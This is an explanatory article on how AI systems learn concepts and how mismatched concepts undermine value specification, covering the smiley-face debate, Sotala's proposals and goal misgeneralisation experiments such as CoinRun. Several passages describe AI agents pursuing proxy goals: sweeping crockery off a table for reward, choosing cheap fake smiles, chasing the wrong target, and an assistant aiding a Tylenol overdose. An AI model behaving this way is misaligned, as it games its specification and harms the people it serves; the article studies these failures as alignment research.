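# Concept learning and concept mismatch in specifying values for autonomous AI agents

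## What is a concept, and why does specifying a value depend on one?

A machine can follow the instruction "do not harm people's well-being" only if it can tell situations that harm well-being from situations that do not. Whatever it uses to tell them apart is its concept of well-being. The people who wrote the instruction have their own concept, and the wording does not guarantee that the two concepts match. A concept mismatch is a difference between the cases a machine groups under a term and the cases the person meant. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of the thinking about it comes from psychology, linguistics and philosophy, where debates about concepts long predate AI alignment.

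How an agent follows an instruction to protect a value can depend on its concept of that value. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, processes a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 milligrams in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 in another. Suppose an assistant instructed to protect well-being receives the 8,000-milligram message. If its concept of well-being covers only how people report feeling, it will help the user find more pills, and by that concept it will have obeyed. If the concept also covers what is happening to the user's liver, the same instruction will lead it to urge emergency treatment.

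Value specification is any method of telling a machine what to pursue or avoid, such as rules, rewards, examples, feedback or written principles. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named specifying the right objective as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment. All of these methods depend on concepts. A rule contains words that the machine has to apply, a reward needs a test for when to give it, and the learner has to work out what each example is an example of.

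### What researchers mean by "concept"

There is no agreed definition of a concept. Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe three main positions in *Concepts*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Most cognitive scientists think concepts are mental representations, items in the mind that stand for things in the world. Some philosophers think they are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others think concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words, which exist whether or not anyone ever grasps them.

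A separate dispute concerns what concepts are made of. On the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. The same conditions would explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But philosophers have struggled to find such definitions. They long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and they have not agreed on a replacement. Definitions also leave some experimental findings unexplained. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify apples as fruit more quickly, although both would satisfy any definition of fruit equally well.

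Psychologists have proposed other structures to account for such findings. A prototype is a set of features that members of a category tend to have, an exemplar is a remembered instance, and a theory is a body of causal knowledge. Theories explain why even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. Shea (2024), in *Concepts* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that researchers have gradually come to accept that people use all of these, drawing on different information on different occasions. Margolis and Laurence still call the question of structure unsettled, and the philosopher Edouard Machery has argued for abandoning the notion of a concept.

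Shea also separates the psychologist's question of how people sort things from the philosopher's question of what a concept refers to. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, but is wrong about it. Shea therefore uses "concept" for the representation and "conception" for the information a person stores with it. For specifying values, it is more useful to define a concept more loosely, as a mental or learned representation that groups situations together and guides how its owner treats them. This definition includes much of what Shea would call conception, which matters because a machine whose term "well-being" refers to the right thing, but which sorts the overdose among the happy cases, does as much damage as a machine whose term refers to something else.

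### Conceptual spaces

In 2000, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical way to picture concepts. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue, weight or pitch, and a concept is a region in that space. The standard example is colour, which has three dimensions in human experience: hue, which runs in a circle; saturation, which runs from grey to vivid; and brightness, which runs from black to white. Each shade is a point, the distance between two points measures how different the shades look, and "blue" is a region. The three dimensions form a single domain because an object cannot have a hue without having a brightness and a saturation. Size is a different domain because an object's hue does not determine its size.

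One way to draw the regions is to average the known instances of each concept, treat that average as the prototype, and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. With prototypes p₁ to pₙ, a point x falls under concept i when its distance to pᵢ is no greater than its distance to any other prototype. The closer a point is to the prototype, the more typical it is of the concept. One simple kind of mismatch arises when two learners have seen different samples. Their prototypes will differ slightly, so they may agree about every clear case but draw the border between blue and green in different places.

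Gärdenfors also conjectured that the categories words express are convex, meaning that if two points belong to a category, so does every point between them. The evidence for colour is good. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, cite Gerhard Jäger's analysis of the World Color Survey, a large collection of colour-naming data from many languages, which supported the conjecture. To investigate why it might hold, they generated many artificial colour vocabularies, each dividing colour space into seven categories, and scored each category by the fraction it filled of the smallest convex region containing it. They then trained simple neural networks on the vocabularies. The more convex a vocabulary was, the more accurately the networks classified colours they had not seen.

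This is an encouraging sign that machines will categorize things as people do, but colour is an easy case. The networks received coordinates from a colour space designed so that distance matches human judgments of similarity. There is no agreed space of this kind for well-being, and philosophers dispute whether pleasure, health or getting what one wants should be among its dimensions. A machine's concept can therefore differ from a person's by having its boundary in a different place or by lacking a dimension that the person uses.

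An agent's ontology is the set of entities and properties it uses to model the world. The agent can only have values about things in its ontology. If it adopts a new model that no longer contains the terms of its goal, it is in what researchers call an ontological crisis.

### Concepts inside a language model

In a neural network, a representation is the pattern of internal numbers by which the model encodes an input. Each pattern is a point in a space with a great many unlabelled dimensions. Some evidence suggests that these patterns can preserve the layout of a conceptual space. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave an early GPT model the names and numerical codes of colours from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. When they systematically scrambled the codes but kept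 the relative distances and directions between colours, the model did equally well, with the right name among its top three answers 36% of the time. That score is modest, but memorisation could hardly explain it, because the scrambled pairs of codes and names were unlikely to occur in the training data.

Researchers also look for concept directions, which are directions in a model's internal space that they can use to read or change the presence of a concept. In Anthropic's study of emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write short stories about characters who felt a given emotion. For each of 171 emotion words, it wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They recorded the model's internal numbers while it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also filtered out variation that appears in neutral text. This gave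 them a direction for each emotion, such as "sad" or "terrified". To read a concept, they measured how far the model's current state extends along its direction. To change it, they added some of the direction to the state, which is called steering. Adding "blissful" while the model processed descriptions of activities raised its preference for those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

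The same measurements on the Tylenol message showed no clear difference between the two doses in the network's early layers, which process the text first. In the later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for 8,000 milligrams, even though the user's words were just as cheerful. So the model internally distinguished feeling well from being safe. The emotion directions as a group also had a familiar layout. Their main axis correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. The researchers did not find this surprising and expected much simpler text models to show something similar.

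People disagree about how far the picture extends to other concepts, partly because they mean different things by it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three claims: that a simple classifier can read a concept from the model's state, that moving the state along a direction steers the output, and that the whole state is a sum of such directions. The emotion experiments support the first two. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some features are approximately directions from the strong hypothesis that all or nearly all are. Results for emotions alone can support only the weak hypothesis.

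Models store many features in overlapping parts of the same space, and as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out, a direction recovered from a limited set of examples may also pick up other things that happened to occur in them. A direction for "well-being" drawn from stories about thriving people might be partly a direction for youth or money. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing that such directions reflect the probabilities of the model's own answers. On that view, they match a human label only as far as the label lines up with those answers. If this view is right, a reading labelled "well-being" is evidence about what the model is likely to answer, and only indirectly about how it groups situations.

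### Defining a concept and specifying it

The researcher Kaj Sotala thought machines might acquire the concept of well-being even though it is hard to define. In 2015, he proposed that they might learn concepts in much the way people do. The proposal's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, states that well-being and rights have no explicit formal definition, but that developers must still instil them. Readers found this contradictory, so Sotala explained in *My new paper* that specifying a concept is more general than defining it. Defining a concept means giving the system necessary and sufficient criteria for what counts as an instance. Specifying it can also mean building the system so that it learns the concept without a list of criteria. One reader compared the two to teaching somebody about the moon by describing it very precisely or by pointing at it.

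Defining a concept and pointing at an instance of it both leave its meaning partly open. If well-being is defined as "health and satisfaction", then "health" and "satisfaction" still need to be defined. Pointing avoids words, but someone who points at the moon is also pointing at a bright disc and a patch of night sky, and the learner has to settle on one of them. Developers who specify a value by pointing don't have to write a definition, but they do have to find out what the system has learned.

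A reward function, for example, assigns a number r(s, a) to each action a in each situation, or state, s. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize the expected sum of its rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by βᵗ, where β is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as an example in which the reward is known: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The rules of chess determine who has won, but there are no such rules for deciding whether a table is clean. Rawat and Rust cite a 2017 remark by Paul Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table. If a designer rewards the robot for having few objects on the table, a robot that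 sweeps the crockery onto the floor will earn the full reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning, as described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The method records what people do in which situations, assumes that they act more or less in their own interests as they see them, and searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. An agent can then pursue that reward in situations that nobody demonstrated. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

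A weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all actions equally good. The method also still needs concepts. If the system's description of a road doesn't include scenery, it will have to attribute a driver's detour along the coast to some other preference or to error.

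### Three ways a specification can fail

Sometimes the machine lacks the concept, meaning that nothing in its representations groups together the cases the person has in mind. Jean Piaget's experiments showed a similar gap in children, who confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until about the age of five. Asking such a child more carefully to pour equal amounts would not help, because the child has no separate notion of volume. Likewise, an assistant with no representation of medical danger needs to learn that concept to understand the Tylenol message, and rewording its orders will not supply it.

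A machine may instead have the right concept while the specification picks out a different one. Suppose developers train an assistant on user ratings, intending to reward it for improving users' well-being. People who are better off usually also say they are pleased, so the ratings fit "the user is well" and "the user is pleased" about equally. The assistant may represent both concepts and act on the second. It could then accurately describe the dangers of 8,000 milligrams if asked, and still help the user find more. More medical knowledge would not fix this, so the developers would have to change the specification, for example by including cases in which pleased users are in danger.

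The remaining possibility is that the concept has no settled boundary where the machine now has to act. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with an AI safety researcher, gives the examples of mass, once physicists learn that special relativity is true, and a hot dog, when somebody produces a new combination of sausage and bread. A machine could match human usage perfectly up to that point and still have no basis for classifying the new case, because people had never decided how the word applied to it. Well-being has many such unsettled cases. If a drug permanently removed the capacity for grief, some people would count taking it as a gain and others as an injury, and their past use of the word would not show who was right. Copying the human concept more accurately would not help here, because somebody has to extend the concept first.

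## What did the early proposals on concept learning argue?

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that a powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, which everyone would agree are not happy people.

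In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the objection self-contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

### Why examples leave a category open

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, accepted that a machine could tell an image of a human smile from an image of a smiley just by checking whether their pixels differ. But the training examples may not determine whether the smiley counts as a smile.

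Labelled images alone do not determine which concept a machine learns. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept classifies each of them as "smile" or "not a smile", which makes 2ᴺ possible concepts. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts, but exactly half of those left classify any given new image as a smile. The labels therefore give no guidance about a new image unless the learner already favours some concepts over others, a preference called inductive bias. A machine whose bias differs from ours can agree with us about every photograph we label but still disagree about whether the molecular smiley is a smile.

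Hibbard found the right answer obvious, and Yudkowsky thought that this was part of the problem. People exclude the smiley because they know what they want the category for, and they do this so quickly that they don't notice they are using their values. New technology can also raise considerations that did not affect the old labels. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is killing, because ancient Greece had no life support. A week later, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the boundaries of moral categories are not "predictively natural". If that is right, a machine that learns only to predict what will happen has no reason to draw a boundary where people's values put one.

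Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defended part of Hibbard's case in the discussion of *Magical Categories*. He argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident, though it might still fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal. Yudkowsky answered that the same object falls under many deep abstractions. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He added that a machine able to separate smiles from happiness is a problem for a plan that rewards it for smiles. Legg's argument gives some reason to expect a capable machine to have the concept of happiness, but not that training on smiles will pick out that concept.

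Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom met a similar difficulty in 2012 with a much simpler instruction. They were considering how to confine an AI that only answers questions, and one option was a rule such as "stay within this lead box here". The rule is hard to define rigorously because the definition must settle whether the machine has left the box if it sends a signal down a cable, or if somebody carries the box to another building. As an alternative, they considered telling the machine which of its actions were good or bad and letting it work out the concept. People usually generalise correctly from such feedback, but in a passage quoted in Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), they warned that people also share a genetic design. The concept of sharing, for example, derives partly from an inherited disposition to return favours. A machine without that disposition might form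 a different concept from a child given the same praise and blame.

### Copying the way people learn

Yudkowsky concluded that developers would have to give up both writing definitions and training AI on human labels. Kaj Sotala's *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (2015) still relied on learning, but proposed changing how the machine learns. If people generalise alike because they share an inductive bias, a machine with the same bias should generalise as they do.

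According to the abstract that MIRI reproduced, there is evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. Engineers might be able to build systems that use similar criteria and so could learn concepts similar to ours. If this worked, nobody would have to list the cases that fall under "well-being", "rights" and every other value word, because a single learning process would produce all the concepts. But the concepts also depend on what the system learns from, so two copies of one learner can end up with different concepts if their bodies, drives or companions differ.

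The abstract names four major challenges, and three of them are differences of this kind. One is the embodied nature of human thought. What a thing means to an animal depends partly on the state of its body. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) illustrates this with an experiment on rats. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but after going without salt they like it, and they want it even before they have tasted it in that condition. A machine that has never lacked salt, sleep or air would have to learn about such changes without experiencing them.

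Evolutionary vestiges are another challenge. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave people a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no regrets. Most people said at once that it was wrong, then offered reasons the story had already ruled out, such as birth defects. Sotala suggests that an evolved aversion to sex with siblings may explain the reaction. A machine that took people's stated reasons at face value would learn a concept of wrongdoing that excludes this case, even though most people consider it wrong.

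Concepts also depend on social experience. In Orissa, India, temples have zones of increasing purity. Dogs and foreigners may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Sotala adopts Haidt's suggestion that children who grow up following such rules come to find ideas of sacredness natural. Two people with the same brain mechanisms can therefore have different concepts of purity, and a machine that copied those mechanisms would still need to learn from living in a particular culture.

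The remaining challenge is to compare how people and machines represent concepts, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the approach had worked. An earlier version of the abstract called all four challenges "possible complications". A reader commenting on *My new paper* pointed out that the paper itself treated embodiment, vestiges and social concepts as core problems, and Sotala changed the wording.

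### The evidence from words and images

In April 2015, Sotala discussed a related hypothesis that, for a given task and kind of data, there may be a best way to organise the data, which any good learner will tend to find. Machines and people might then form similar concepts even if their mechanisms were very different, so copying the human mechanisms would matter less. Researchers now call a broader version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis.

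The evidence in Sotala's post came mainly from word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that places the word in a space with many dimensions. A program starts with arbitrary vectors and adjusts them until they help with some task, such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the resulting spaces had an orderly layout. If v(x) is the vector for a word x, then

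v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen).

The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although nobody designed the program to produce this pattern. The program has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject the same sentence with "her" in place of "his". It does this better if its vectors record gender, and the simplest way to record gender is along a common direction.

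English and Mandarin word embeddings also turned out to have similar layouts. Researchers trained both in a single space and required certain known translations to lie close together. Other translation pairs, which the program had not been given, ended up close together as well. Similarly, a Stanford group trained a system to place images from eight categories near the words for them, then showed it images from two categories it had not been trained on. It placed these in roughly the right area, so that a picture of a cat landed among the cat words. Google researchers did the same with 1,000 categories.

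Sotala anticipated the objection that these programs learned from human language and so picked up the human way of dividing the world. Their results would then be little evidence about a machine that learned on its own. He accepted the criticism as fair but thought the results "mildly suggestive" for a machine that learns from human feedback. When people label some actions as "leaving the box" and others as staying in it, their answers reflect a way of seeing the situation, and the machine might recover it as the language programs recovered gender. The criticism is also weaker for present-day language models, which learn mostly from human text.

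The comparison with feedback is weaker than it looks because sentences that mark gender occur throughout any large body of text, while the labels for "leaving the box" would cover only the cases that the trainers had thought of. The results also concern only rough position in the space, since the image systems could place a new kind of picture near the right word but often not at it. A molecular smiley face would presumably also land near "smile", and Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it should count as a smile.

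### The evidence from brain scans

Word vectors can resemble the way people talk without resembling anything in their heads. To connect the two, Sotala used multivariate cross-classification, a method from neuroscience. Volunteers look at apples and bananas in a brain scanner, and a program learns to identify the fruit from the scans. The volunteers then touch the fruit without looking, and the program classifies the new scans. The program was trained only on scans of people looking at fruit, so if it does better than chance, the brain activity for seeing a banana must have something in common with the activity for touching one.

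Svetlana Shinkareva and colleagues used this method in 2011 to compare words with pictures. They showed people the written names of tools and dwellings and, separately, line drawings of the same things. A program trained to recognise the two categories from brain activity for the drawings could also recognise them from activity for the words, and vice versa. The researchers then trained the program on the word scans of all but one participant and tested it on the remaining participant's picture scans. It identified the category reliably (p < 0.05) for 8 of the 12 participants. At that threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such success among twelve people on average, so the result is good evidence that people's brains have something in common when they think of a tool, whether they read its name or see it.

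It is harder to say how much they have in common. The program only had to separate two very different classes of familiar object, and it still failed to reach the threshold for a third of the participants. It could succeed if the brain activity for "tool" and "dwelling" differed in one shared respect, such as whether the object is something to hold. It could therefore succeed for two people who disagree about whether a tent is a dwelling. Sotala concluded only that people of similar background have relatively similar concept spaces, and a result for tools and dwellings may not extend to concepts like well-being and rights.

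### Measuring the match and training for it

Sotala then made two proposals for machines. One was to map a person's concept space onto a machine's, as the researchers had done with English and Mandarin. An experimenter would record a person's brain activity as they think of various concepts, and the machine's internal activity for the same concepts. Suppose h(c) is the person's pattern for concept c and m(c) is the machine's. A simple version would look for a single linear transformation W that brings W·h(c) as close as possible to m(c) for a set of known concepts. The mapping would then be tested on concepts left out of the fitting. If "cat" was left out and W·h(cat) landed closer to m(cat) than to the machine's pattern for any other concept, the two spaces would have a similar shape in that region.

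Such a mapping would be much better than asking the machine what it means by a word. But it would still compare typical cases, since a person who thinks "cat" in a scanner is probably thinking of an ordinary cat. To test whether the boundaries match, the experimenter would have to include unusual cases, and Yudkowsky complained that people cannot foresee most of those.

The other proposal was to make matching human concepts part of the training. While the machine learned to predict things, its designers would also require that a program trained to recognise concepts in human brain scans be able to recognise them in the machine's internal activity. Sotala thought this might force similarities beyond those that come from learning about the same world. One drawback is that the requirement covers only the concepts in the scans. Another is that once the machine has been trained to satisfy the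 program, doing so is weaker evidence that its other concepts match human ones.

Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the post, suggested instead that a second network could learn to turn the machine's compressed internal states into sentences, giving it an inner monologue that people could log and read. Sotala liked the idea but noted that the machine's concepts would change as it learned, so the second network would need retraining. Without knowing for certain what the new concepts meant, people couldn't supply reliable examples for the retraining. Cannell proposed training both networks together so that the language would adapt along with the concepts. The sentences would stay useful to the machine, but the people reading them would have no independent way to check that "well-being" still meant what it had before.

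### Would good learners converge anyway?

Cannell mainly argued that the worry was overblown, and he remarked that it came from "AI philosopher types" rather than machine learning researchers. At least one philosopher sided with him. In *You Are What You Eat*, Clark (2015) was "not so sure" that the best learning machines would be alien intelligences.

Cannell argued that once the data, the goal of learning and the limits on computing power are fixed, the optimisation problem has a single best solution, apart from different ways of encoding it. Real learners never reach it because the search would take far too long. But he argued that fewer solutions remain as learners get closer to it, so good learners of any kind should organise the data in nearly the same way.

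Sotala replied that this would lead machines and people to similar concepts only if the best organisation for a digital computer were also the best for living cells, and the human brain had evolved to use something close to it. He doubted that the best organisation was the same for cells and chips, though engineers could get around this by building a machine that was not fully optimised for its hardware. Whether the brain comes close to the optimum probably depends on the subject. When people judge an object by both sight and touch, they combine the two in nearly the way that Bayesian statistics recommends. Abstract mathematics is too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for it, so Sotala expected human representations of it to be poor.

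Cannell's best evidence came from vision. The brain's first stage of visual processing breaks an image into small striped patches, known as Gabor filters, and most layered machine vision systems develop similar filters when trained on natural images. He also thought evolution had hard-wired little of the cortex, which begins with random connections and seems to learn everything from vision to physics with the same general method. Sotala agreed that there was good evidence for a single learning method, but he thought people also have a specialised capacity for understanding one another, and that genes probably tune learning towards what was useful to our ancestors.

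Cannell's argument is weakest for values because it assumes that the learners are optimised for the same target. Another commenter asked whether anyone knew what the brain had been optimised for, so that engineers could give a machine the same target. Without the same target, even two perfect learners would have different best solutions. Learners that score almost equally well can also differ substantially. For example, a learner that counts the molecular smiley as a smile and one that does not will score exactly the same on photographs of people. Learners can be expected to converge on edges and stripes, which are in every image and useful for almost any visual task, but this is little evidence that they will converge on concepts whose boundaries depend on the learner's goals.

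### Values as concepts

By 2016, Sotala had come to think that what a learner wants shapes many of its concepts. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* starts with the complaint that proposals for machines that learn human values have no satisfactory account of what those values are. The closest available account was the economist's notion of preference. Given the state of a person and the world, a preference determines which of two or more options the person chooses. If the choices satisfy certain consistency axioms, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to the options the person prefers.

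Experiments have shown that people violate the axioms, but Sotala thought it a bigger problem that preferences describe what someone chooses and not why. As a result, they represent conflict within a person poorly. In a test called Less Is More, children point to one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, knowing that they will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five anyway, so anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Similarly, a drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it.

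Choices also do not distinguish wanting from liking, which depend on separate processes in the brain, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala's intuition was that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want, such as the object of a compulsion. Preferences also contain no reasons, so they give no guidance on how a person's values might develop or how they should extend to new circumstances. For example, after the aeroplane was invented, American courts had to reconsider how far upwards a landowner's property reaches.

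The alternative comes from reinforcement learning, which separates reward from value. Reward is what an agent receives at a given moment. The value of a situation s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward after t steps and β, as before, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that some action in situation s₁ brings a reward of 1 and that β is 0.9. If four other situations, s₂ to s₅, each lead to s₁ in one step, each has a value of 0.9, however different they look. A situation ten steps away has a value of about 0.35. Sotala expected a successful organism to develop a common concept for s₂ to s₅, because it should treat them in the same way, and to place that concept close to its concept of s₁.

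DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games similarly formed internal representations of Space Invaders in which positions with similar values lay close together, even some that looked quite different on the screen. Positions that looked alike but had different values lay further apart.

On this account, human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which people have received rewards. People come to value the concepts and the situations for their own sake. Rewards include food, pleasant emotions and perhaps the satisfaction of needs such as autonomy. Sotala suggested that the brain records much of a concept's value as affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with it. Affect spreads to related things, as value should on this account. Someone assaulted on a particular street may become afraid at the thought of walking there, and someone afraid of snakes may first refuse trips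 to the zoo and later become anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one.

A machine could learn a person's values by first working out what that person finds rewarding, then mapping the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and finally using the map to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. Where the person's values conflicted, it would try to predict how the person would resolve the conflict after considering it from several perspectives.

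### Objections to the 2016 definition

Sotala listed several weaknesses in his own framework. It would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas, and it was too vague to make new predictions. It also did not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, even though preference had been criticized for the same failing. The project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, which recommended a $20,000 grant for Sotala's research, had described plans for experimental work as well as a literature review. The 2016 paper acknowledges the institute's support but reports no new experiment, so its evidence consists of earlier findings that fit the theory.

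The definition also makes the 2015 plan look harder. If rewards shape concepts, copying the brain's learning mechanisms is not enough, because a machine with the same mechanisms but different rewards would group situations differently. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that people draw moral boundaries according to what they value. Sotala's value learner avoids part of the problem by modelling the person's rewards rather than relying on its own. But it still has to map the person's concepts, which requires a way to compare human and machine representations, the last of the four challenges from 2015.

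Sotala compared the framework with a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, which treats a person's values as a reward function and searches all possible computer programs for one that would explain the person's actions, giving more weight to simpler programs. In principle, this search could find any value that a computer can represent, but Sotala objected that a preference for simpler programs might not be enough to guide it towards plausible human values. Psychology could narrow the search. This is the best argument for Sotala's 2016 account, which, whatever its faults as a definition, gives the machine a more human inductive bias than simplicity alone.

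The hardest cases arise when a machine can change the person. If it ranks outcomes by how much reward people would get from living in them, it may favour rewriting their brains so that they find everything rewarding. Sotala proposed judging the machine's actions by people's present values and forbidding the rewriting if people holding those values would not approve of it. He would let the machine nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, but only on the same condition. Both rules depend on the machine's concept of approval and on where it draws the line between a nudge and a rewrite. A month of conversation with a persuasive assistant could change what someone wants as thoroughly as surgery, and a machine that classed it as advice would not ask for permission.

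## How can a machine agree with every example and still learn a different concept?

Labelled examples fit many concepts, as Yudkowsky's count of possible images showed, and a learner's inductive bias helps determine which one it learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that chance plays a part, for example through the random numbers a network starts from.

Chance can make a large difference to what a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with the same design, training data and equally good test scores often behave very differently in real-world use. The tests don't reveal this because their examples come from the same source as the training examples. Biases can also favour a feature that nobody intended. For example, image classifiers often rely on the background of a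 picture, which may match the label only in training. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed mathematically in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that simple classifiers can make this kind of mistake even on easy tasks.

### What an agent does with a small mismatch

Suppose developers want a system to recognise outcomes in which people are content. In all their training examples, the people who are content are smiling and the others are not, so "content" and "smiling" fit the examples equally well. The system learns "smiling", perhaps because smiles are easier to detect. The developers then give it 1,000 new options. In 400 of them, people are smiling and content, in 500 they are neither, and in the other 100 they are smiling but not content.

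If the system only labels the options, it gets 100 wrong and is 90% accurate. Now suppose it is an agent that must carry out one of the 500 options it has labelled good. If it chose at random, it would be wrong one time in five. But it may also have to keep costs down, and paying people to smile may be cheaper than improving their lives. If the cheapest of the 500 options makes people smile without making them content, an agent that minimizes cost will choose wrongly every time.

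Let S be the set of options in which people smile, C the set in which they are content, and c(x) the cost of option x. The options with both smiles and contentment are all in S, so

min c(x) over S ≤ min c(x) over S ∩ C.

The easiest way to get smiles therefore never takes more effort than the easiest way to get both smiles and contentment, and it takes less whenever there is a shortcut. More accurate labelling may not help. If the developers reduced the number of misjudged options from 100 to one, the system would be 99.9% accurate, but the agent would still choose the remaining false smile if it took the least effort.

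Not every mismatch is this harmful. If people in the 100 options had been content without smiling, the system would still have been 90% accurate, but the agent would only have overlooked some good options. And if cost were unrelated to contentment, the cheapest option would be wrong no more often than a random one. The harm comes from wrongly accepting options that cost less than the good ones, and an agent that can devise its own options has more chances to find them. Agents also act many times in a row, and the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that over a long run, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

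### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level.

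Reaching the coin, going right and going to the wall had all earned the same reward in training. To tell the last two apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 trials. They expect agents to learn goals that rely on simple features or bring more frequent reward, and moving right seems easier to learn than finding a coin. The coin had some influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

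Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and trained alongside a bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its penalties. They also showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When the sum was 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. The dialogues were consistent with both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering". Shah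 and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

One remedy is to train on cases where the possible goals require different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that instead used concept extrapolation to generalise correctly without any reward information from the new levels.

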